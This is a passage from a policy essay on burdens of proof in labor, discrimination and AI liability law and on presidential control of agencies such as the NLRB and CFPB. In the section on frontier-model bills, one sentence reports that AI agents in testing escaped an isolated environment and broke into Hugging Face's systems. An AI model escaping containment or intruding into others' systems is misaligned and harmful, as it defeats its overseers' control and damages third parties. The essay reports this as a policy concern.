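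Galina Meister had less success against a German company that rejected her twice for a software job without an interview and would not say whom it had hired. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to see the company's file, though a refusal to disclose anything could count toward a presumption of discrimination. The German courts eventually rejected her claim. The accounts clerk could face the same difficulty, because she too would need some evidence before the burden of proof shifted.

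A firm may also have no records to produce. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in 1946, when workers at the Mt. Clemens Pottery Company sought pay for time their employer had not recorded. The court let workers in that position rely on a reasonable estimate, which the employer then had to disprove. Otherwise employers could have protected themselves by keeping no records.

American discrimination law shows that the burden of proof can change while the regulator stays the same. Suppose a hiring test excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. In 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court made workers prove that such a practice served no legitimate business purpose. Congress reversed this in 1991, so the employer now has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still has to hear both sides,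 but the worker now wins if the evidence about the test's value is inconclusive.

### Older rules for doubtful cases

Latin American labor law has a general principle for such cases, *in dubio pro operario*, or "when in doubt, for the worker". The Uruguayan jurist Américo Plá Rodríguez treated it as part of a broader duty to protect workers. Under Mexico's labor code, if a provision is unclear, the reading that favors the worker prevails. Peru's constitution does the same, but only if the doubt is insurmountable. Argentina went further in 2008 and told judges to resolve doubts about the evidence in the worker's favor too.

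The principle does not specify how much doubt about the evidence is enough for it to apply. If a judge found for every worker whose claim had a 5 percent chance of being true, she would treat the worker's loss as 19 times as important as the firm's. Mexico has a more precise rule for disputed facts. Employers must keep records of matters such as pay and attendance, and if an employer fails to produce them, the court presumes the worker's account of those matters is true until the employer disproves it.

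Courts in many countries apply a similar rule to unclear contracts, reading them against the party that drafted them. Suppose an AI company's terms promise "unlimited use" in one clause and set a monthly cap in another. Under a 1993 EU directive, the customer gets the reading that favors her. The usual justification is that whoever drafted the contract could easily have made it clearer. In a deal between two businesses, the rule can therefore favor the larger one if the smaller one wrote the contract.

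American courts interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it only as a last resort. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employee whose employer had given his tax details to a hacker wanted to bring a group claim in arbitration. His contract was unclear about whether he could, and a lower court interpreted it against the employer. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. It held that federal law required the employer's actual consent to group arbitration, and that a tie-breaking rule could not establish that consent.

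### Europe's presumption for app workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the most important new presumption about work managed by software. Companies such as Uber often treat drivers and couriers as self-employed, which denies them a minimum wage and sick pay. Under the directive, if the facts indicate that a company directs and controls a person's work, she is presumed to be an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. If a courier presents facts suggesting that the company dropped her for using these rights, it must prove that it had another reason.

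Requiring signs of control first makes the presumption much more accurate. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, so a presumption that covered every worker would be wrong for most of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers are misclassified and the other 800 are truly self-employed. If there are signs of control for 180 of the first group and 120 of the second, the presumption covers 300 people and is correct for 60 percent of them. The companies can then try to rebut it for the other 120.

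The strength of the presumption depends largely on which signs of control count. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five and required any two. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, a study of Germany's plans, the final text leaves the conditions to national governments. The legal blog Global Workplace Law & Policy (2025) describes how negotiators, amid lobbying by the platform companies, replaced an EU-wide presumption with a duty on each country to create its own. A government that demands strong proof of control could formally comply while helping few couriers, although the directive requires each presumption to be effective and to make proceedings easier for workers.

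Only four of the 27 EU governments put the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. An EU directive generally does not bind private companies until a country puts it into law, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use the new presumption against a delivery app. Even after Germany acts, the presumption will cover existing contracts only from 2 December 2026 onward. Countries also need not apply it in tax and social security cases, where unpaid contributions can be the largest sums at stake.

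Subcontracting could weaken the presumption further. In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. A rider who contracts with a small fleet company may already be an employee, so a presumption of employment does little for her if that company disappears without paying her. The directive requires governments to give such riders the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform, where appropriate by making the platform share liability. Bronowicka and Kocher would prefer to ban subcontracting riders.

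### Defective software and a withdrawn proposal

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces its 1985 product liability rules, treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person still starts with the burden of proving that the product was defective, she suffered damage, and the defect caused it.

Suppose AI software overheats a home boiler and causes a fire that destroys the kitchen. If the owner shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the software didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such fires, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

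The logs may not show why the software did what it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely, the court must presume a defect, a causal link, or both. This might not help her much in an American court, where "more likely than not" is already enough. But German judges, for example, normally have to be convinced that a claim is true, so having to show only that it is likely makes her case much easier to prove.

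According to an article in the National Law Review, the directive justifies these rules by the manufacturer's better access to information rather than the victim's greater need. It also gives manufacturers some protection. They can rebut every presumption, ask for evidence from the person suing them, and escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That last defense could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often cannot predict how their models will behave.

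EU judges had already moved in this direction. An article on Mondaq describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective because its model failed unusually often, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. The same reasoning should suit software even better, since every copy of a version has the same flaws.

None of this would help the accounts clerk, because the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 might have helped, because it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in hiring as an example. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement,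 and it did so later that year.

### Colorado gives applicants information without a presumption

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Developers of these systems and the companies using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that followed the law's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

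The law never took effect. Many technology companies warned that it would drive businesses out of Colorado, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state repealed the law and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops the duty of care. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

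If the clerk lived in Colorado, the employer would have to tell her what part the software played within 30 days of rejecting her. She could then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. She could also correct errors and ask for a person to reconsider her application, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer and developer would have to keep records for three years, though the law does not entitle her to see trade secrets.

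She would still have to prove discrimination under the older laws, without any new presumption in her favor. The new law creates no right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The law lets the attorney general adopt presumptions about when software has "materially influenced" a decision. Such presumptions might be more useful than they look, as New York City's experience shows. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but employers judge for themselves whether their software is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others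 were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might have decided that its software was not covered. If the law presumed that any software that scores applicants is covered, the employer would have to prove that its own was not.

### An agent with a duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, who must put another person's interests before her own. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to place similar duties on AI agents that shop, book travel or manage accounts for people. Warner's office (2026) presented the draft as a chance to "tilt the balance back towards consumers". The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it.

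Suppose an agent books a $310 hotel room that pays its provider a commission, although an equally good room nearby costs $240. The AI AGENT Act would forbid this, because the agent would be helping its provider at the user's expense. No contract could waive this prohibition. The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office. If the records included the rooms the agent had considered, the user could see the cheaper one without suing for the information.

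The bill therefore deals with access to evidence at the start, but its presumption favors the provider. If a recognized private body has certified an agent, the law would presume the agent complies until someone proves otherwise. This could encourage providers to seek certification, and it would make the certifier's independence as important as it was for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

The bill also does not decide who pays when an agent makes an honest mistake, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. It assumes that users can make their interests clear to an agent and understand what it did. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, these conditions do not yet exist. A duty of loyalty would be harder to extend to hiring software, whose customer is the employer. Putting the clerk first would betray the employer and be unfair to the other applicants.

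### Is a new model safe until proven dangerous?

The burden of proof can determine whether the public gets a frontier model at all. In the US, a company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a dietary supplement generally needs no approval, and the agency must prove that it is unsafe to remove it from the market. Companies sold the herbal stimulant ephedra for years while reports of heart attacks and strokes accumulated, and the agency did not ban it until 2004.

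The proposals for AI range between these rules:

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The developer must meet a federal program's criteria before release | The model stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer can contest it later | The model stays available, apart from a possible suspension of up to 45 days on a preliminary finding |
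| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |

The formula for the clerk's case applies here too. Suppose keeping a safe model off the market would cost $20 billion and releasing a dangerous one would cost $2 trillion. The government should then block any model with more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. A court might not consider a 2 percent chance an imminent catastrophe, so under Anthropic's bill the model could stay on sale even though the expected damage would be twice the cost of blocking it.

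Under drug-style approval, a strict regulator could keep a safe model waiting indefinitely, because no existing test can show that a model has less than a 1 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe. Drug regulation offers evidence both for and against requiring proof of safety. Frances Kelsey, an American reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market because its maker had not proved it safe. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. But after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by more than half. George Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman blamed the new rules for most of the decline, though others pointed out that the decline had begun earlier.

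A legislature can decide how much risk is too much separately from who has to prove it. For example, it could require the government to prove only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The developer would still know much more about the model than the government, which is the best reason to give the developer the burden of proof. An approval system would also give the developer a reason to produce evidence quickly, because delay would hurt it. If the government had to persuade a court instead, the developer would benefit for as long as the evidence stayed unclear.

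A burden of proof that applies only at release may come too late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To prevent this, a law would have to make developers prove that their testing is secure. Warner has proposed a companion bill that would require secure testing before release.

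### What firms do when the burden shifts

Spain provides some of the best evidence on app workers, and suggests that a presumption can be slow to work. In 2021 the country began to presume that delivery riders were employees. Deliveroo announced that summer that it would leave, though it blamed the cost of competing there. The delivery company Glovo kept using self-employed riders for more than three years. In December 2024 it announced that it would hire them, the day before its chief executive was due to testify in a criminal investigation of its labor practices. Fines and the threat of prosecution may have mattered more than the presumption. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo, but that claim follows a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that predates the presumption.

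California introduced a broader presumption in 2020. A company had to treat workers as employees unless it could prove that they were free from its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an independent trade. Uber, Lyft and other companies then spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure that exempted app drivers, and voters approved it that November. In a 2024 study for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, Liya Palagashvili and colleagues found that self-employment fell by about 10.5 percent in the affected occupations and total employment by 4.4 percent. Total employment would not have fallen if companies had simply turned contractors into employees. But the pandemic reached California within weeks of the law taking effect, so the law's effects are hard to separate from the pandemic's.

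There is less evidence about AI tools. In March 2026 the economist Roland Fryer wrote that firms were scrapping hiring algorithms that had outperformed human judgment, because an Illinois law against discriminatory AI exposed them to lawsuits. If so, some applicants may now face more biased decisions than before. But the law had been in force for less than three months, and nobody has yet shown how many firms did this or how their hiring changed. A firm may also drop a tool because it was biased, which was the law's purpose.

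Fryer proposed letting each company choose how to bear the burden. It could open its systems to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep them closed and pay the full cost of any harm. A company with safe software would find the audit cheap, while one with something to hide would prefer to keep its systems closed. The regulator could then learn something about a company's software from its choice. This works only if companies know how risky their systems are, and a startup may not.

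### Firms that did nothing wrong

The main objection to a presumption is that it makes blameless firms pay. Defenders of the presumption reply that a blameless firm can rebut it, which is a good answer if the firm has records that settle the question, as Deliveroo presumably did. But if a rebuttal would cost $40,000 in lawyers and experts, and the applicant offers to settle for $15,000, a blameless firm will probably pay. If applicants learn this, some will bring weak claims to collect settlements.

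The reply is weakest for a small firm that bought its software. The firm may not have access to the vendor's training data or earlier tests, so a presumption against it would penalize it for lacking information it could not easily get. The vendor has that evidence, and a legislature could place the burden of proof on the vendor instead. Colorado's new law moves partway toward this. If an applicant proves discrimination, the court divides fault between the employer and the developer, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own misconduct to the other.

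Applicants can be blameless too, and under the ordinary rule they lose whenever the evidence is missing. Legislators can reduce both kinds of mistake by requiring the applicant to show something first, such as a pattern of rejections, and by making it cheap for the employer to rebut the claim. For example, an employer could clear itself by paying an independent laboratory $3,000 for a standard test. Fewer innocent employers would then settle for $15,000, and an employer that refused the test would have trouble explaining why.

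## Who controls a protective agency once it exists

A duty to protect workers, or a burden of proof that favors them, has no effect until officials apply it. A president who dislikes a protective law can leave its text alone and change who applies it, how much money they have and which cases they bring. The National Labor Relations Board is the best-documented example. Congress last made a major change to the Board's statute in 1959, yet workers' rights under it have shifted with nearly every change of party in the White House.

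### Appointments

The president nominates the five members of the National Labor Relations Board for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. According to Semet's *Political Decision-Making at the National Labor Relations Board* (2016), Congress wanted every member to represent the public in 1935, and the early members came mostly from universities and government. President Eisenhower chose a management lawyer in 1953. Since the Reagan years, presidents of both parties have regularly picked people from management or labor. By the 1990s, presidents and senators were negotiating packages of nominees so that each party could fill its own seats with partisans.

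Suppose a union contract gives a delivery company the general right to manage its business, and the company wants AI software to set drivers' schedules. In 2019 a Republican majority on the National Labor Relations Board ruled that such a clause could let an employer make changes like this without bargaining. The statutory duty to bargain had not changed when a Democratic majority reversed that ruling in December 2024, as Labor Notes' *Dark Clouds Gather at the National Labor Relations Board* describes. After the reversal, the company would have to bargain unless the contract mentioned the subject.

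Many rules have moved back and forth this way. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, reported in 2024 that the Board had acted on all ten of the US Chamber of Commerce's top priorities during President Trump's first term. President Biden's appointees then began to undo that work.

### How much members' politics affects their votes

Cooke and Gautschi (1982), in *Political Bias in NLRB Unfair Labor Practice Decisions*, studied selected cases from 1954 to 1977 and concluded that the Board's decisions depended heavily on "shifting political winds". By Semet's account, they found that decisions varied with the member's party, the party of the president who appointed him, and whether a union or an employer had brought the case, but not with members' ages or earlier jobs or the makeup of the Senate.

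Semet collected close to 3,000 decisions from 1993 to 2007 and analyzed 2,675 of them. Panels of three members decide most cases, and the Board appears to assign cases to panels at random. A difference between panels is therefore better evidence of political influence than a difference between decades, when the cases may have changed too. In complaints against employers, each additional Republican on a panel lowered the chance of a ruling at least partly in labor's favor:

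| Panel | Share of all cases | Predicted chance of a ruling for labor |
|---|---|---|
| Three Democrats | Just under 8% | 90% |
| Two Democrats, one Republican | 51% | 84% |
| One Democrat, two Republicans | 40% | 75% |
| Three Republicans | Under 1% | 60% |

More than 90 percent of cases went to mixed panels, where changing the majority would alter about nine results in 100. The last row rests on fewer than 27 cases, so the 60 percent is a rough guess. That figure fell to 31 percent when Semet used a stricter definition of a win that accounted for who had appealed. The ruling of the administrative law judge who first heard the case was the best predictor of the outcome.

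Other researchers found less partisanship. Paul Secunda examined 140 decisions from 1967 to 2004 on employer conduct so harmful to workers' rights that nobody has to prove a bad motive. He found that members of the two parties were about equally likely to vote for a violation, which he attributed to their shared wish to get the law right. But Semet points out that, by Secunda's figures, Boards with a Democratic majority found violations in 85 percent of these cases, compared with 54 percent for Boards with a Republican majority.

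In *Ideological Voting on the National Labor Relations Board*, Turner argues that ideology often predicts votes on contested questions, but he accepts that more than 90 percent of the Board's decisions are unanimous. He also cites a 1995 study estimating that members' preferences affected at most about 20 percent of complaints.

These findings are reasonably consistent. Most complaints depend on facts, such as whether a supervisor threatened someone, and members of both parties usually defer to the judge who heard the witnesses. They split on the cases that decide what the law means. In a count of disputed decisions from 1985 to 2000, the Republican Peter Hurtgen sided with employers 97 percent of the time, and the Democrat Margaret Browning sided with labor 98 percent.

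Counting wins probably understates how much appointments matter. Semet left out the dozen or so cases a year that the full Board hears, which tend to raise the most important legal questions. One ruling on management clauses can affect thousands of workplaces, most of which never have a case before the Board. Unions and employers also adjust to the Board they have. Terry Moe, who studied decisions from 1948 to 1979, found that labor's success rate moved in the direction the new president favored after an election and then drifted back to about half. If a friendlier Board attracts weaker complaints, unions may not win more often even though the law has moved in their favor.

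### Removal

Removal protection is a legal rule that lets the president dismiss officials only for stated reasons. Under the labor statute, those reasons are neglect of duty and malfeasance. The rule is meant to make a president wait for vacancies before appointing new officials.

On January 27, 2025, President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) whose term ran until 2028. He said he fired her because her decisions "unduly disfavored" employers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. A federal appeals court voted 7 to 4 to reinstate her, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold (Georgetown Law's *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB*). In March Trump also fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent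 with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the FTC's removal protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him. The Court concluded that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and files lawsuits for the United States. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal.

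The best argument for the ruling is democratic, because voters can hold a commissioner to account only by voting out a president who controls one. Roberts added that officials who are free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. A president elected to help workers could make the same democratic argument. On his first day in office in 2021, Biden fired the Board's general counsel, a Trump appointee with ten months left in his term, although that job never had removal protection.

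Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that the president can now effectively exercise the broad power Congress has given these agencies to make law and judge disputes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the historical record on removal was much more mixed than the majority claimed, and that the Court was upsetting more than a century of practice.

The decision covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that those rules, including the labor board's, are now legally precarious.

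The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors and held that Trump had to give one of them, Lisa Cook, notice and a chance to answer before he could remove her. The majority relied on a historical precedent, the national bank that the First Congress set up outside the president's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is the only exception so far, and later cases may also depend on founding-era precedents. An AI regulator would have trouble finding such a precedent.

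### Quorum

Wilcox's firing left the Board with two members, one short of the quorum, or minimum number, it needs to decide cases. Two of its five seats were already empty, partly because the Senate had refused the Democratic chair, Lauren McFerran, another term in December 2024. The Board went 345 days without a quorum.

Regional offices could still investigate, and administrative law judges could still hold hearings. But a losing employer can appeal a judge's ruling to the Board, and no court will enforce the ruling until the Board has decided, so an employer could delay enforcement just by appealing. The fired organizer in the earlier example earned $200 a week less in her new job. Another 345 days would add about $10,000 to what her old employer owes her and keep her away from her colleagues for that much longer.

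In December 2025, the Senate confirmed two new members of the National Labor Relations Board, which gave Republicans a 2 to 1 majority. They still could not easily change the law because, by tradition, the Board does not overturn its precedents without three votes (CHRO Association, *The National Labor Relations Board is back in business*, 2025). No statute requires this, but the custom kept the Biden-era rulings in place for several more months.

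James Macy joined the National Labor Relations Board as its third Republican in August 2026. *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 51 to 47, along party lines, to confirm him and give David Prouty, a Democrat, another term. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would start rethinking many union-friendly precedents.

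The Board's first reversal ended a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during legally protected activity, such as swearing at a manager in a bargaining session (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). Because the Board relied partly on procedural grounds, its view of the issue remains uncertain and some other precedents may become easier to challenge, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

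*New NLRB Attacking Historic Gains for Workers Under Biden-Era Board* (2026), from the electrical workers' union IBEW, names the 2023 *Cemex* decision as a likely target. Under *Cemex*, if an employer's lawbreaking invalidates a union election, the Board can order the employer to bargain with the union without a second vote. If the Board overturns the decision, employers that break the law and lose the case could again get a second election.

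### Enforcement

The Board can decide only the cases that its general counsel brings, and nobody can appeal a decision not to bring one. The general counsel can also ask a court for a quick order, for example to put a fired organizer back to work while her case continues. Semet cites figures showing between 43 and 104 such requests a year under President Clinton and between 15 and 28 under President George W. Bush. A worker fired during a union campaign had the same rights under both presidents, but under Clinton she was much more likely to return before the vote.

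Trump's appointees have used the same discretion. In May 2025 the acting general counsel told regional offices to stop seeking full reimbursement of the expenses workers run up after being illegally fired (People's World's *Trump’s NLRB chief cuts remedies to workers for company law-breaking*). His successor has published a list of 13 precedents that she has asked or plans to ask the Board to revisit (Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*), but she did not order her staff to send her suitable cases.

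Another agency's enforcement choice directly affects the accounts clerk, because hiring software can unintentionally exclude people with disabilities. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to discrimination claims based on unequal effects rather than intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on such effects. Congress wrote that kind of claim into the employment statute in 1991, and it is still there.

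### Money and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress can weaken an agency through its budget without debating its purpose. The National Labor Relations Board received the same $274 million every year from 2014 to 2022, while inflation cut its value by about a fifth. Congress can also restrict how an agency spends its money. In 1940 it stopped funding the Board's economic research division, and the Taft-Hartley Act later barred the Board from hiring anyone for economic analysis. More recently, budget laws have barred the Board from letting workers vote online in union elections.

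The designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to prevent this. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after a financial crisis in which several agencies had shared responsibility for mortgage customers and treated them as a secondary concern. The bureau's single purpose was to protect consumers of financial products, and the president could remove its single director only for cause. The director could draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal cap, so the bureau did not depend on annual budgets.

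The design worked well for consumers for more than a decade. By early 2025 the bureau had won them about $21 billion in refunds, canceled debts and other relief. Critics complained that a single director with guaranteed funding answered to nobody. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will, but in 2024 it upheld the funding.

Independent funding protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from Congress but not from its own director. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop most work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April he tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to about 200, which led to a long court fight. The bureau dropped many of its lawsuits. In July Congress lowered the bureau's annual funding cap from about $823 million to about $446 million.

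The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", but that November the administration began arguing that the Federal Reserve had none because it was running at a loss. A judge rejected the argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million. The bureau still had its consumer mandate, but its staff were relying on court orders to keep their jobs.

A legislature could avoid this by making the transfer automatic instead of waiting for the director to request it, though the director could still leave the money unspent. The bureau was also easy to redirect because a president had to replace only its one director.

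### What Congress can still build into an AI agency

*Slaughter* would change little for the AI regulator that the FRONTIER Act proposes, because the president can already remove an Under Secretary of Commerce at will. The ruling matters more for anyone who hoped to create an independent AI commission modeled on the FTC.

Congress may be able to place an agency outside the president's control if the agency can investigate but not punish. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tested AI models and published the results might therefore keep its removal protection, while a separate agency under the president enforced the rules. If the testers found that a hiring system screened out people with disabilities, the president could stop the enforcers from suing but could not suppress the finding. No court has ruled on such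 a design for AI, and it would be harder to defend if the testers could compel companies to cooperate.

The Congressional Research Service lists other options. Congress could require a quorum, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. It could prescribe the procedures for a decision, use the Senate's power over nominees, or take back some of the powers it gave away. Gorsuch doubts that the last option is realistic, since a president would probably veto it.

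Supermajority voting rules protect existing policy. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four votes to act. Three members from the president's party could not repeal a rule that protects job applicants, but three members who favored such a rule could not adopt one either. The president could also fire the two members of the other party and leave their seats empty, which would leave too few members to act. The old rule would remain, but nobody could enforce it. The labor board's quorum rule had a similar effect in 2025. It was meant to prevent a few members from making hasty decisions, but it let one dismissal stop all the board's decisions.

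A detailed statute is harder for an agency's leaders to disable. If Congress gave rejected applicants a right to see their scores and let them sue to enforce it, the right would not depend on who ran the agency.

### Independence rules in Europe

European law gives some regulators the protection that American ones have lost. Under the EU's 2016 data protection law, each country's data protection authority must act with complete independence, choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. A government can dismiss an authority's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

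Hungary broke an earlier version of these rules at the start of 2012, when it replaced its data protection supervisor's office with a new authority and ended his six-year term more than two years early. The European Commission sued, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, holding that a government could not avoid the rule against dismissal by reorganizing the office. But his term would have ended that year anyway, and his successor kept the job.

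The AI Act gives regulators weaker protection. It requires national authorities to be independent and to have adequate money and staff, but it has no comparable list of grounds for dismissal. Countries must appoint their data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, to oversee AI used by police, border officials and courts. But they can assign hiring software to an ordinary market inspectorate, whose head may have much less protection from dismissal.

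The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no independence from it, although the Commission itself must be independent of national governments. The directive on equality bodies requires governments to protect these bodies from outside influence and give them enough resources.

European rules have an advantage over American ones because an outside institution can enforce them. A Hungarian government could not on its own repeal the data protection law or appoint the judges who heard the case. The remedy still came too late to help the official concerned.

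### Do neutral agencies last longer?

A natural conclusion from the labor board's history is that a legislature should choose a neutral mandate. If an agency favors neither side, neither party needs to destroy it, and companies and workers can plan around stable rules. The events of 2025 are a fair first test, because one administration confronted agencies of several kinds within a few months:

| Agency | Whom its law favors | What happened in 2025 |
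|---|---|---|
| Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service | Neither unions nor employers | Lost most of its staff until a court intervened |
| Federal Election Commission | Neither party | Lost its quorum after a firing and two departures |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumers and competition | Lost its Democratic members but kept working |
| National Labor Relations Board | Mainly workers who organize | Could not decide cases for most of the year |
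| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumers | Stopped most work and faced mass layoffs |

The mediation service is the hardest case for the theory because its neutrality did not protect it. Congress created it in 1947 to help unions and employers settle disputes. It has no power over either side, and both use it. Yet it shrank from about 200 employees to roughly a dozen within weeks of a March 2025 order from an administration that wanted a smaller government.

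The FTC is a more complicated counterexample. It protects consumers, so its mandate is not strictly neutral, but it covers nearly every industry and both parties have used it. The president fired its Democratic members without trying to close it, and in 2026 its Republican leaders were demanding documents from AI companies. That suggests an agency lasts if each party wants its powers. The EEOC has survived similarly. Its law protects people of every race and both sexes, so its new leaders could shift its focus from policies with unequal effects to complaints about diversity programs.

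An agency that survives by changing direction may be of little use to the people who relied on it. In 2024 the FTC tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in 2025 it gave up defending the ban in court. Its policy changed about as much as the labor board's, though the FTC has a much broader mandate.

The protective labor statute has also lasted longer than the theory predicts. It is 91 years old, and both parties have repeatedly tried and failed to rewrite it since 1959. A divided Congress makes protective and neutral laws alike hard to change. Five agencies under one president are too little evidence to settle the question, but their record gives little reason to make an agency neutral just to help it survive.

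### Several routes to protection

Protection is also safer if no single official controls it. American labor law and discrimination law are a useful comparison, because the same administration weakened the main federal agency for each in the same year.

A worker cannot sue her employer for most violations of the labor statute, even if the general counsel declines to act. States can rarely step in, because federal labor law displaces theirs. When the Board lost its quorum, New York and California passed laws to let their labor agencies take over some of its work. Federal judges blocked both laws before the end of 2025.

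The EEOC, state agencies and workers themselves can all enforce discrimination law. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's right to sue Workday. By late 2025 it was closing complaints of unequal effects, but Mobley's case went on because the law lets him bring it without the agency's approval. State agencies could also keep investigating under their own laws. The clerk could still have sued, though the EEOC would no longer have investigated her complaint for free.

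Something similar happened after February 2025, when the consumer bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing the bank Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. New York's attorney general sued the bank in May. Customers already had a class action, which Capital One offered to settle for $425 million. A federal judge rejected that first settlement as inadequate after attorneys general from several states objected.

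These alternatives also have weaknesses. Lawsuits are slow, and Mobley will have waited more than three years for a hearing on whether his case can be a class action. Private lawyers choose claims that might pay, so they may ignore small harms. Since 2018 employers have been able to require workers to bring claims individually in private arbitration instead of suing as a group, and many consumer contracts have similar terms. Congress can also preempt state laws. Protection spread over many institutions is harder to remove, but one federal statute could still close several of these routes at once.

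A state can also divide control of a single agency among several officials. The governor of California appoints two of the five board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. Each official can remove only their own appointees, so no governor could do to this agency what Trump did to the labor board in one day. Legislators may amend the ballot measure that created the agency only in ways that further the measure's purpose. Still, in 2025 business groups and Governor Newsom persuaded the board to narrow the rules on hiring software, without replacing any members.

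## Who pays for protection, and which weaker party comes first

If a protective agency makes employers spend $1 million on testing their hiring software, the money has to come from shareholders, customers, employees or future applicants. Some of them may be poorer than the people the agency set out to help. Some economists therefore think regulators should not try to shift money toward weaker parties, because taxes and benefits can do it at a lower cost.

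### The case for using taxes instead

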